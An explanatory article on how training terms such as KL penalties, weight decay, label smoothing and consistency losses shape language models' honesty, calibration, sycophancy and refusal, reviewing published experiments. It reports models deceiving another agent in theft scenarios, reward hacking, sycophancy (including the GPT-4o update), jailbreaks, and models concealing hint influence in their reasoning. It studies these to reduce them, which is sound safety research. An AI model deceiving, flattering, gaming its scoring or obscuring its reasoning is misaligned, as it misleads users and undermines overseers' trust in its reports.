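In the reinforcement learning runs, an engineer who chose the KL penalty's coefficient to maximize reward would tend to pick a low one, because undetected lies earn the most reward. Some developers go further and remove the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large training runs that succeeded without it. The paper also points out that a KL penalty limits how far a flawed reward can move a model but doesn't correct the reward.

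### A loss designed to reduce deception

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, honesty was a side effect of an ordinary penalty, whereas *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes an auxiliary loss designed to produce it. The design draws on research that links empathy to overlap in how the brain represents oneself and others.

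Their method uses pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model is planning to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar named Bob is planning the theft and the model has to recommend a room to him. The loss is the average squared difference between the activations in the two cases:

$$R_{\text{SOO}} = \frac{1}{n}\lVert A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{other}}\rVert_2^2$$

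Here $A_{\text{self}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ each contain $n$ activations from the attention part of one chosen layer. The formula resembles a feature-distance penalty, but compares one model's activations on two prompts instead of two models' activations on the same prompt. The idea is that a model will be less likely to mislead Bob if it processes advice to him as it would process advice to itself.

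In the main test, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks where it is, and the model deceives him if it names the room with a cheap object. Two further scenarios are a treasure hunt and an escape room whose key is in one of two rooms. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training, averaged over five seeds. It also shows scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability marked out of 10.

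| Test | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 2.7 |
| Escape room | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |
| Treasure hunt | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

The loss greatly reduced deception in the main scenario, whereas asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The two larger models were also much more honest in the other scenarios, though their MT-Bench scores dropped by about 0.4 points. Mistral kept its general ability but still lied almost every time in the treasure hunt.

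One danger of this loss is that a model might stop distinguishing itself from other people. To check, the researchers described a situation in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and asked where Bob would think it was. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95 percent of the time.

These results don't show a general change in honesty. Like the test prompts, the training prompts are about thefts and rooms, so the models may have learned to give Bob the answer they would give themselves in that kind of situation. The evidence on how the loss works is mixed. In Gemma, the difference between the two sets of activations did not shrink in the feed-forward layers, where the researchers usually measured it. They found a reduction only when they measured the attention layers instead.

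A useful control would be to train the same models to match pairs of prompts unrelated to self and other, then repeat the tests. If deception fell just as much, overlap between self and other would not explain the drop.

Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that earned rewards for luring another agent into a trap. Adding the loss made it move more like an agent with no incentive to deceive. The researchers acknowledge that all their settings were simple, and they propose testing the method on models that conceal their intentions over long periods. They also note that the method might be less effective if a model could deceive itself.

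### Confidence and label smoothing

A model can avoid deliberate falsehoods and still mislead people by sounding surer than it should. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and researchers usually measure it by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

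where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ are their accuracy and average confidence. In the yes-or-no example, the original model's error is $|0.80 - 0.95| = 0.15$, or 15 percent, and the regularized model's is zero.

Overconfidence in neural networks is an old problem. In 2017, Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's output scores by a constant to change its confidence. Label smoothing is meant to prevent overconfidence during training. In ordinary training, the target probability for the correct token is 100 percent. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is 90 percent for that token, and all the tokens in the vocabulary share the remaining 10 percent equally.

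Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction fine-tuning made several open models overconfident. They then fine-tuned models with and without label smoothing. The table shows MMLU results after fine-tuning on the Tulu 3 dataset.

| Model | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, smoothing | ECE, no smoothing | ECE, smoothing |
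|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1% | 2.0% |

Smoothing changed accuracy by half a point at most but reduced calibration error by more than two-thirds in every model. The benefit was smaller with another dataset, Alpaca, where Llama's calibration error fell from 11.3 to 7.3 percent. An engineer who compared only accuracy would see no reason to use smoothing and might remove it because standard implementations use a lot of memory.

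Smoothing doesn't teach a model which of its answers are doubtful. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ possible tokens, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of

$$(1-\beta)\,p + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where $\beta$ is the smoothing rate. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a large vocabulary, a model that minimized this loss exactly would report about 90 percent on answers that are always right and 54 percent on answers that are right 60 percent of the time. It would be underconfident on both. Smoothing improves calibration in practice because fine-tuned models tend to err in the other direction.

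Huang and colleagues found that smoothing helped less in Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights than in the 8-billion-weight version. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary is less able to concentrate probability on one token, so it has less overconfidence to correct.

There is less evidence on weight decay. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) measured calibration while tuning weight decay for single classifiers and for ensembles, which combine several models' predictions. Training without weight decay hurt ensembles much less than single models. But these results don't show how weight decay affects a language model's confidence. Researchers could find out by measuring the calibration of models pretrained at several decay settings, such as those Han and colleagues used to study safety training.

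### The KL penalty and made-up answers

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at reasoning but less reliable about facts. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on math problems with and without a KL penalty (coefficient 0.04). They counted a math answer as correct if any of four attempts was right. They also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and SelfAware, which includes questions that have no answer. The table shows results for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

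| Model | Training | Math | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 41.0% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 24.9% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 35.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 49.8% | 56.4% | 51.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No penalty | 72.4% | 41.2% | 35.3% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KL penalty | 60.2% | 57.6% | 49.1% | 9.5% |

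Without the penalty, the smaller model gained 20 points in math but lost 14 on TruthfulQA, and its calibration error doubled. The penalty prevented most of this damage but also halved the gain in math. The larger model and two other training algorithms showed the same pattern. Here too, a developer who looked only at task accuracy would remove the penalty.

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to rewarding or penalizing every token of a response according to whether the final answer is right. Training then reinforces faulty steps that happened to lead to a right answer and discourages sound steps in responses that ended in a wrong one. The smaller model became overconfident when they trained it only on its correct responses, while training it only on its incorrect ones made it less certain even of answers it got right. The KL penalty reduced the calibration error in both cases.

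The penalized models also learned less math, so the penalty might simply have slowed training. Stopping the unpenalized run when it reached 51 percent in math and comparing its other scores with the penalized model's would test this. Li and colleagues' own alternative, which limits the penalty for making a token more likely, is some evidence against this explanation. It brought the smaller model to 60 percent in math while keeping TruthfulQA at 46.5 percent and the calibration error at 13.2 percent. Li and colleagues report no error bars for these comparisons.

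TruthfulQA measures accuracy more than honesty. SelfAware comes closer to measuring honesty, because a model that invents an answer to an unanswerable question presents a guess as knowledge. The calibration test measures confidence as the share of ten sampled responses that agree, which may differ from how sure the model sounds to a user.

### Yielding to a user's mistaken view

Models often change a correct answer to match a user's opinion, which researchers call sycophancy. Consistency training is meant to prevent this by training a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user has hinted at an answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this.

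The output loss acts on the model's answers. The researchers record the original model's answer $y$ to a question $x$, then add a hint to the question and train the model to give the same answer:

$$R_{\text{out}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{hint}})$$

The activation loss acts on the model's internal state before it answers:

$$R_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{hint}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

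Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and layer $l$ of the model being trained, and $h_{\theta_0,t,l}$ is the original model's. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens after the hint, which are the same in both prompts. The researchers gave this loss a coefficient of 0.0001 because even small gradients from it could greatly change behavior.

Five models were trained on questions with hints at wrong answers. The table shows how often each model resisted such hints on MMLU, along with its ordinary MMLU accuracy.

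| Model | Resisted: original | Resisted: output loss | Resisted: activation loss | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: output loss | Accuracy: activation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
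| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both losses made the Gemma models about 10 to 15 points better at resisting wrong hints. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, the output loss improved resistance by 3 points, but the activation loss hardly helped and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The two losses also changed the models differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training on the output loss made the model's answers more consistent but pushed the two sets of activations further apart.

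Irpan and colleagues trained models to ignore jailbreaks in the same way. In Gemini, the output loss cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test from 68 to 3 percent, while the activation loss cut it only to 52 percent. But the output loss also made the model answer fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. On another test, the share of these it answered fell from 98 to 73 percent with the output loss, and to 95 percent with the activation loss.

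These tests of sycophancy used only wrong hints, so a model could do well by ignoring all hints from users. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct hints in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of consistency training, including the two above. They then chose questions the models got wrong without a hint, and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one.

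Before training, the models followed both correct and wrong hints more than half the time. Training taught them to give hints less weight, but not to judge whether a hint was right. They followed both kinds much less afterwards, and the drop was about the same for each. Across the four methods, the drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

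The losses explain much of this, since a model can minimize any of them by ignoring the hint. In 144 of the 239 training cases with correct hints, Gemma's own answer without the hint was different, so the output loss trained it to reject the right answer. Adjusting the targets for whether the hint was correct mostly made the training less effective.

The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. Gupta and colleagues always put it before the question during training. Among hints that had been about equally persuasive, the activation loss removed 82 percent of Llama's sycophancy when the hint came before the answer options but only 17 percent when it came after them. A test that used only the training position would have missed this weakness.

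Like the KL penalty, consistency training uses the original model's behavior as its standard, so it can preserve bad behavior as well as good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them to confirm users' answers to math problems. The activation loss then raised the sycophancy rate by another 18.8 points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. The output loss raised it by 10 points on average, but this increase was not statistically significant because the direction of the change varied too much between runs.

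The same two losses sharply reduced some other faults. In models trained to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, they lowered the rate of this behavior by 55 and 49 percentage points. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure for consistency disrupts these exploits because they vary from prompt to prompt, but reinforces agreeing with the user because that habit is stable. Across the wider set of consistency methods they tested, the increase in sycophancy almost disappeared in Llama models that had already been instruction-tuned, so the risk is greatest when developers apply consistency training before instruction tuning.

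Consistency training can also make a model less open about what influenced it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta et al., 2026) found that after training with the output loss, models that still followed a hint mentioned it less often in their reasoning. A test that counts only changed answers would not detect this.

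## Whether an unmonitored training term can change values unnoticed

In several of the experiments above, an engineer who tuned a term for accuracy would have removed a protection for refusal or honesty without realizing it. But researchers designed those experiments to look for such effects. In ordinary development, engineers set a term's coefficient for speed, stability or accuracy and may never check how it affects the model's other behavior.

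The argument that a term could change a model's values unnoticed in this way has five premises:

1. Loss and standard benchmarks do not fix value-relevant behavior. D'Amour and colleagues trained models with equivalent held-out scores that differed in fairness.
2. Extra terms affect which solution training reaches. This is provable in simple models, and weight decay measurably changes the attention layers of language models.
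3. Value-relevant behavior is among the things that differ. The evidence is good for KL penalties and harmful answers, mixed for dropout and stereotypes, and thin for weight decay and refusal.
4. The difference survives later training and is large enough to matter. For weight decay and safety, this rests on one set of experiments, by Han and colleagues.
5. Developers choose coefficients without measuring value-relevant behavior. In recent technical reports, the reasons they give concern loss, stability and efficiency.

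All five premises have to be true of the same term. The KL penalty has large effects on harmful answers and honesty, but engineers often add it to limit changes in behavior, so they have some reason to check. Weight decay is a better test of the argument because it acts throughout pretraining and few people would expect it to affect refusal. For weight decay, the fourth premise is the weakest. Even if all five premises hold, they show only that behavior changed. To call that a change in values, we would also need evidence of a stable disposition behind it.

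### Whether equal scores can hide a difference

An obvious objection to the first premise is that models with equal scores might simply behave the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a likely example. Beam is a language model with 501 billion weights from the company Reflection, whose engineers tuned its weight decay and learning rate on smaller models. Gradient updates make a weight matrix $W$ grow, while decay shrinks it. If the updates are roughly perpendicular to the weights, the two effects balance when

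$$\lVert W\rVert \approx \frac{\eta\,\lVert U\rVert}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

Here $U$ is the update, $\eta$ is the peak learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of each weight that decay removes per step at that peak. Once the weights $W$ reach this balance, each step at the peak learning rate changes them by a fraction $\eta\lVert U\rVert/\lVert W\rVert \approx \sqrt{2\lambda}$ of their size. The learning rate cancels out, so it affects only how large the weights are, while decay determines how fast their direction changes. Beam's peak $\lambda$ was 0.00018, which gives a change of about 1.9 percent per step.

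Reflection's engineers varied the learning rate from half to 1.4 times its best value while keeping the decay fixed, and found that validation loss was "generally flat". They had expected this, because normalization layers largely cancel the overall size of the weights, so models with larger or smaller weights compute nearly the same function. In this case, models with equal loss probably do behave the same way.

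However, the loss would look just as flat if the models differed only on rare inputs, such as harmful requests. In experiments by Han and colleagues, Llama-type models with a billion weights and weight decays of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 averaged 44, 45 and 45 percent on five standard tests after pretraining. The model with a decay of 1.0 nevertheless did best after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, which revealed a difference in how well the models could learn that was not visible in the earlier scores.

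### Data and chance

Researchers who think that data matter more than training settings would challenge the second premise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude from their experiments that architectures and other settings "can be freely optimized for training efficiency". But they did not test refusal, so this advice is safe only for a developer who cares only about the tasks measured in those experiments.

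Even if data have the largest influence, smaller influences could still matter. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports stereotype tests on two sets of models. One set contains ten versions of the 410-million-weight Pythia model that differ only in their random seed, and the other contains 25 models with a billion weights each that differ only in their training data. Together, they allow a comparison between the influence of data and that of chance. A third set that differed only in weight decay would show how the influence of weight decay compares with both.

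The best objection to the third premise is that many of the reported differences in bias and refusal come from single runs, so they could be due to chance. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three different random seeds and tested them for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. Some biases were consistent across seeds, but others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. MMLU scores varied somewhat less than the bias scores.

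When the researchers combined the results across seeds, they found reliable patterns. Chance is therefore a good reason to distrust a difference between two single runs, but it doesn't show that no difference exists. If changing the seed moves a model's refusal rate by five points and changing the weight decay moves it by two, the seed matters more than the weight decay for any one model.

Suppose a developer trains 20 models with the same weight decay setting but different random seeds, and the setting makes each model answer two more harmful requests in every hundred. Averaged over the 20 models, the effects of the seeds would largely cancel out, but the effect of the weight decay would remain.

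### Whether later training removes the difference

A pretrained model goes through a lot more training before release, which could overwrite the effects of weight decay. This is the main objection to the fourth premise. Beam shows how much later training can change refusal. Reflection trained a separate version of Beam for safety. Reinforcement learning raised that version's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3 percent in relative terms but lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5 percent. Reflection then trained the final model to imitate both this version and one trained for technical work, which partly reversed the changes. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4 percent and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9 percent.

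If a developer keeps adjusting these stages until refusal reaches a target, a small difference from pretraining may disappear. But the final Beam model imitated two versions that came from the same pretrained model, so an effect of pretraining could have been present in both.

Some effects of pretraining do last. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that stereotypes emerge early in pretraining and level off in later stages. The title of *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* states a similar conclusion about cognitive biases. But these results concern biases, not refusal, and a bias that comes from the pretraining data could persist regardless of how much weight decay is used.

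The result from Han and colleagues is more relevant because the difference they found appears only after further training. How well a model learned from fine-tuning depended on the weight decay. They varied only the weight decay, so they can reasonably say it caused the difference.

The evidence that this matters for safety is still weak. It comes from a single test of 100 prompts, and the later training was three passes over a fine-tuning dataset, with no reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues warn that results may differ for larger models and other kinds of later training.

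### Two models with the same scores

A thought experiment shows how a difference could stay hidden through most of this process. Suppose a developer pretrains two models identically except for weight decay, which is 0.1 for model A and 0.3 for model B. Both then receive the same safety training, and an insurance company fine-tunes each one on the same 5,000 harmless conversations with its customers. The table uses invented figures.

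| Stage | Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Validation loss | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| Pretraining | Average benchmark score | 61% | 61% |
| Safety training | Harmful requests answered | 2% | 2% |
| Customer's fine-tuning | Score on the customer's task | 90% | 90% |
| Customer's fine-tuning | Harmful requests answered | 8% | 25% |

The first two rows are close to real results. Han and colleagues pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with these two decay settings and got losses of 2.609 and 2.621, with average scores of 61 and 60 percent. The rise in harmful answers is also realistic. Cao and colleagues found much larger rises after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

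The idea that weight decay would cause the gap between A and B is speculative. Han and colleagues found that models that learned more from fine-tuning sometimes lost more of their earlier performance on standard tests. If refusal fades in the same way, B would lose more of it. But B might also have learned more from its safety training, which could make its refusals harder to undo, and then A could lose more.

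If the gap were real, it would have gone unnoticed, because the developer chose the decay by validation loss and benchmarks, and neither showed a difference. A refusal test before release would not have revealed it either, because both models answered 2 percent of harmful requests at that stage.

The insurance company could discover the problem by testing its fine-tuned model on a few hundred harmful requests. But it has only model B, so it would see compliance rise from 2 to 25 percent and probably blame its own data. That would be partly right, since B refused reliably before the fine-tuning. Someone would have to fine-tune A on the same data to learn that the decay setting also contributed, and the developer may never have trained A.

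The developer could first have detected the difference when choosing the weight decay. That would have meant giving each candidate model the safety training and a round of harmless fine-tuning, then counting how many harmful requests it answered. Each candidate would have needed more than one run, because changing the random seed alone can produce a gap this large.

### Noticing a change and tracing its cause

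Developers and outside firms test models before release. Reflection, for example, had outside companies test Beam's resistance to attacks and its ability to assist in hacking. One could therefore object to the fifth premise by arguing that it doesn't matter how developers choose a coefficient, since tests would catch a harmful result. This is a good objection when the released model is already harmful and somebody tests for that harm.

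A failure at OpenAI shows what can happen when nobody monitors how training affects a model's values. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

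OpenAI blamed the updated model's sycophancy on a change in the training objective. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that an added reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the influence of the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The new reward worked much like an auxiliary loss, and simple arithmetic shows how one can reverse a model's preferences. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count with a coefficient $\lambda$, training favors flattery when

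$$0.6 + 0.9\lambda > 0.8 + 0.5\lambda$$

which is true for any $\lambda$ above 0.5. The main reward still prefers honesty, but it no longer decides the outcome.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline evaluations before release missed the problem. Human testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly "off", but users had rated it well in trials, and OpenAI released it.

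Once users complained, OpenAI could quickly undo the recent update by restoring the previous version, even before it knew exactly which part of the update was at fault. The effects of weight decay are much harder to investigate. By the time anyone notices a change in behavior, the pretraining run may be months old, and there is usually no second model that differs only in its decay setting. Repeating the run would be expensive. Beam's pretraining, for example, took almost four weeks on 6,144 GPUs.

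A developer who found that a new model refused too little would therefore probably add more safety training. This might solve the immediate problem for users, but the developer would then carry the same decay setting into the next model. The setting might also have affected behavior that nobody tested, or make the new safety training easier to undo. A developer can learn from tests before release that something is wrong without learning that a training term is responsible.

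### How developers choose coefficients

Some developers have published technical reports that show how they make these choices, including *DeepSeek-V4*, the *Beam Model Technical Report* and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. The table includes a router z-loss, which discourages extreme scores in the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts.

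| Model | Setting | Purpose or basis given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Weight decay of 0.1 | None |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Balancing loss of 0.0001 | Prevent extreme imbalance within a sequence |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Balancing loss of 0.0001 | Use the experts evenly |
| Beam | Balancing loss of 0.0005 | Keep experts balanced on data unlike the pretraining data |
| Beam | Router z-loss of 0.00001 | Prevent extreme router scores |
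| Beam | Peak weight decay of 0.00018 per step | Lowest validation loss, predicted from smaller models |

At Beam's peak learning rate, its weight decay is equivalent to an AdamW setting of about 0.24, more than twice the usual 0.1. The number Reflection gives looks tiny only because it is the fraction removed per step.

Every purpose in the table concerns efficiency, stability or loss. Developers also carry settings over from one model to the next. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adopts the settings of Nemotron 3 Super with a few changes, such as a different learning rate schedule. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) started with a balancing coefficient of 0.01 because OLMoE, the model it studied, was pretrained with that value.

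That study then raised the coefficient to as high as 0.8 while continuing to train the model. The experts' workloads became much more even, but the MMLU score fell from 49 to 42 percent. The researchers reported perplexity and five tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming at each setting. These measures showed a loss of capability, but they couldn't show an effect on refusal or bias.

A training setting that takes up one line in a table can have a large effect inside the model. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the model's token embeddings as exempt from weight decay. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) simulated the effect of such a choice. With a decay of 0.1, embedding values that received a gradient at every step settled at a typical size of about 0.07. Without decay, they had reached 0.14 after 20,000 steps and were still growing. It is unknown whether this affects how a model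 treats people.

Reflection had unusually explicit rules for changing Beam's pretraining. Its engineers tested each proposed change on a series of smaller models and calculated its compute efficiency, which is the computation the old method would need to reach the same loss, divided by the computation the new method used. They accepted a change if it reliably improved this ratio without hurting stability or downstream test results, and they treated differences of less than 5 percent as noise. The rules included no explicit criterion for refusal, bias or honesty.

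Reflection did use refusal tests to compare other training choices. Enlarging the safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion weights, with the same data and methods, cut mistaken refusals by 48.7 percent and made the model slightly worse at handling harmful requests. The engineers also periodically combined many pretraining changes into a larger test model and collected feedback on how it performed in later training. This might have revealed a large effect on refusal, but it would have been hard to trace the effect to any one change.

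DeepSeek tested its pretrained models on knowledge, reasoning, programming, mathematics and long documents. It adopted two techniques that stopped sudden jumps in the training loss, one of which keeps certain activations between −10 and 10. It reports that the techniques did not reduce performance, but that the reason they work is still unknown.

Measuring refusal across many settings is feasible, at least in fine-tuning. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports how often a model refused harmless requests under 60 combinations of training settings. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unethical", a crude method that takes almost no compute. Doing the same for pretraining settings would take more compute, because each setting needs its own pretrained model. A developer that already trains small models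 to choose its weight decay could reuse them, although results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

The fifth premise therefore has reasonable support, but only from what companies publish. A company could compare refusal rates across weight decay settings without publishing the results.

### Why weight decay may soon rise

Developers may soon have to train more on repeated text, which calls for weight decay much stronger than 0.1. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Kim and colleagues at Stanford, cites estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 percent, while the computation developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold. If every developer kept weight decay at 0.1, its effects on behavior would be the same from model to model, and existing safety training would already work around them. It may not work around the effects of stronger decay.

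To study this situation, the researchers limited the training data to 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each. When they also tuned weight decay, the best value rose with model size, from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, and larger models consistently did better.

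The researchers note that developers often take the usual weight decay of 0.1 from earlier work, such as the 2020 GPT-3 paper. The researchers chose their new values by validation loss and used three tests of science knowledge and common sense to check that lower loss meant better performance. This is sensible for a study of data efficiency, but a developer who copied the method would raise weight decay about thirtyfold without learning how it affected refusal, bias or honesty.

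Other work also points toward stronger regularization. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced its measure of overfitting by about 70 percent. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which tested dropout rates of up to 0.4, found that mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Beam, overfit more than ordinary models when trained on repeated data. Reflection already repeats some of Beam's training data many times.

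Such a large increase goes well beyond the evidence that training settings have little effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared weight decays of 0.033 and 0.1, a threefold difference. Han and colleagues tested weight decays of up to 10, but trained their models on the data only once.

The best setting also depends on how the developer will use the model. Kim and colleagues got their lowest loss by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. The average worked best when each model had weaker weight decay and more passes over the data than would be best for a model used alone. Repetition strengthens memorization and weaker decay slows forgetting, so training models this way might also make each one more likely to reproduce private text.

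## How to test a training term for effects on values

A developer who plans to raise weight decay from 0.1 to 3 can find out whether the change affects refusal, bias or honesty, but comparing one new model with one old one isn't enough. Two runs with identical settings also produce models that behave differently, so the test has to show that the term changes behavior by more than chance does. The following procedure works for any regularizer or auxiliary loss:

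1. State which behavior the term might change, how to measure it, and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Train matched runs at several coefficients, including zero.
3. Repeat each setting with several seeds.
4. Give every model the same post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant).
5. Measure the behavior before and after post-training.
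6. Report every metric, including those that did not change.

The smallest change that matters depends on how people will use the model. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day and its model refuses 90 percent of them. If refusal falls to 87 percent, the model answers 300 more of these requests a day. A developer who would reject a setting for that reason needs an experiment that can detect a three-point drop. Choosing this threshold before the experiment also stops the developer from deciding afterwards that an unwelcome result is too small to matter.

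Developers should test several coefficients because an effect can reverse. Bordia and Bowman's gender-bias penalty, for example, reduced bias at moderate strengths but increased it at 1.0. The runs should use the same data, number of steps and learning rate schedule. For weight decay, developers also need some runs with a different learning rate, because decay changes the effective learning rate. Anyone who picks the coefficient with the best bias score should confirm the result on new runs, which Webster and colleagues did not do in their dropout experiment.

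Measuring only once can hide an effect. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took one partly trained model with a billion weights and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens, using different text for each copy. All the copies then had the same instruction tuning, followed by the same preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two replies. For each copy, the researchers calculated the refusal lost in that last stage:

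$$E = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests refused. Before preference optimization, the copy trained on safety-related text and the copy trained on web text differed by about one point. The web copy then lost 32 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 24. A test before this stage would have missed the difference, while a test only at the end couldn't show whether the safety copy had started higher or lost less. Lu and colleagues varied data instead of a loss term, but a developer can make the same comparison between coefficients.

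Combining all metrics into one score can also hide an effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dimensions of alignment did not change, but the model gave aligned answers about 18 points less often on questions about self-interest, such as whether it would take more resources than its task needed.

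### Equal steps or equal capability

Suppose a model fine-tuned with a penalty answers 10 percent of harmful requests, and one fine-tuned for the same number of steps without it answers 20 percent. The penalty reduced harmful answers, but perhaps only by slowing learning. If the unpenalized model also answered 10 percent earlier in training, when its loss matched the penalized model's final loss, stopping at that point would have worked just as well.

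Comparing models at equal steps shows what will happen if a developer adds the term and changes nothing else, while comparing them at equal loss tests whether the term does anything beyond changing how much the model learns. The distinction matters in emergent misalignment because, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, harm on other subjects depended mainly on how well the model had learned the harmful data. Almost any term that slowed learning would therefore look protective at equal steps.

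To compare models at equal loss, researchers can save checkpoints throughout training and plot behavior against the main loss, measured without the extra term. Complete runs of different lengths are better, because a checkpoint saved midway has not gone through the low learning rates at the end of the schedule. Even then, one model may need more steps to reach the same loss, which gives the term more time to affect it, so it is safer to report comparisons at both equal loss and equal steps.

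Models with equal loss can differ in capability, which can distort safety scores. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026) fine-tuned four chat models on tasks with checkable answers and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often replied to these requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of a model's answers alongside their safety, since high perplexity can be a sign of incoherent text.

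They also tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the weight changes from fine-tuning to preserve safety training. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on grade-school math problems. SafeLoRA has two rows because they selected one version for accuracy and another for safety.

| Version | Math accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
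| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |

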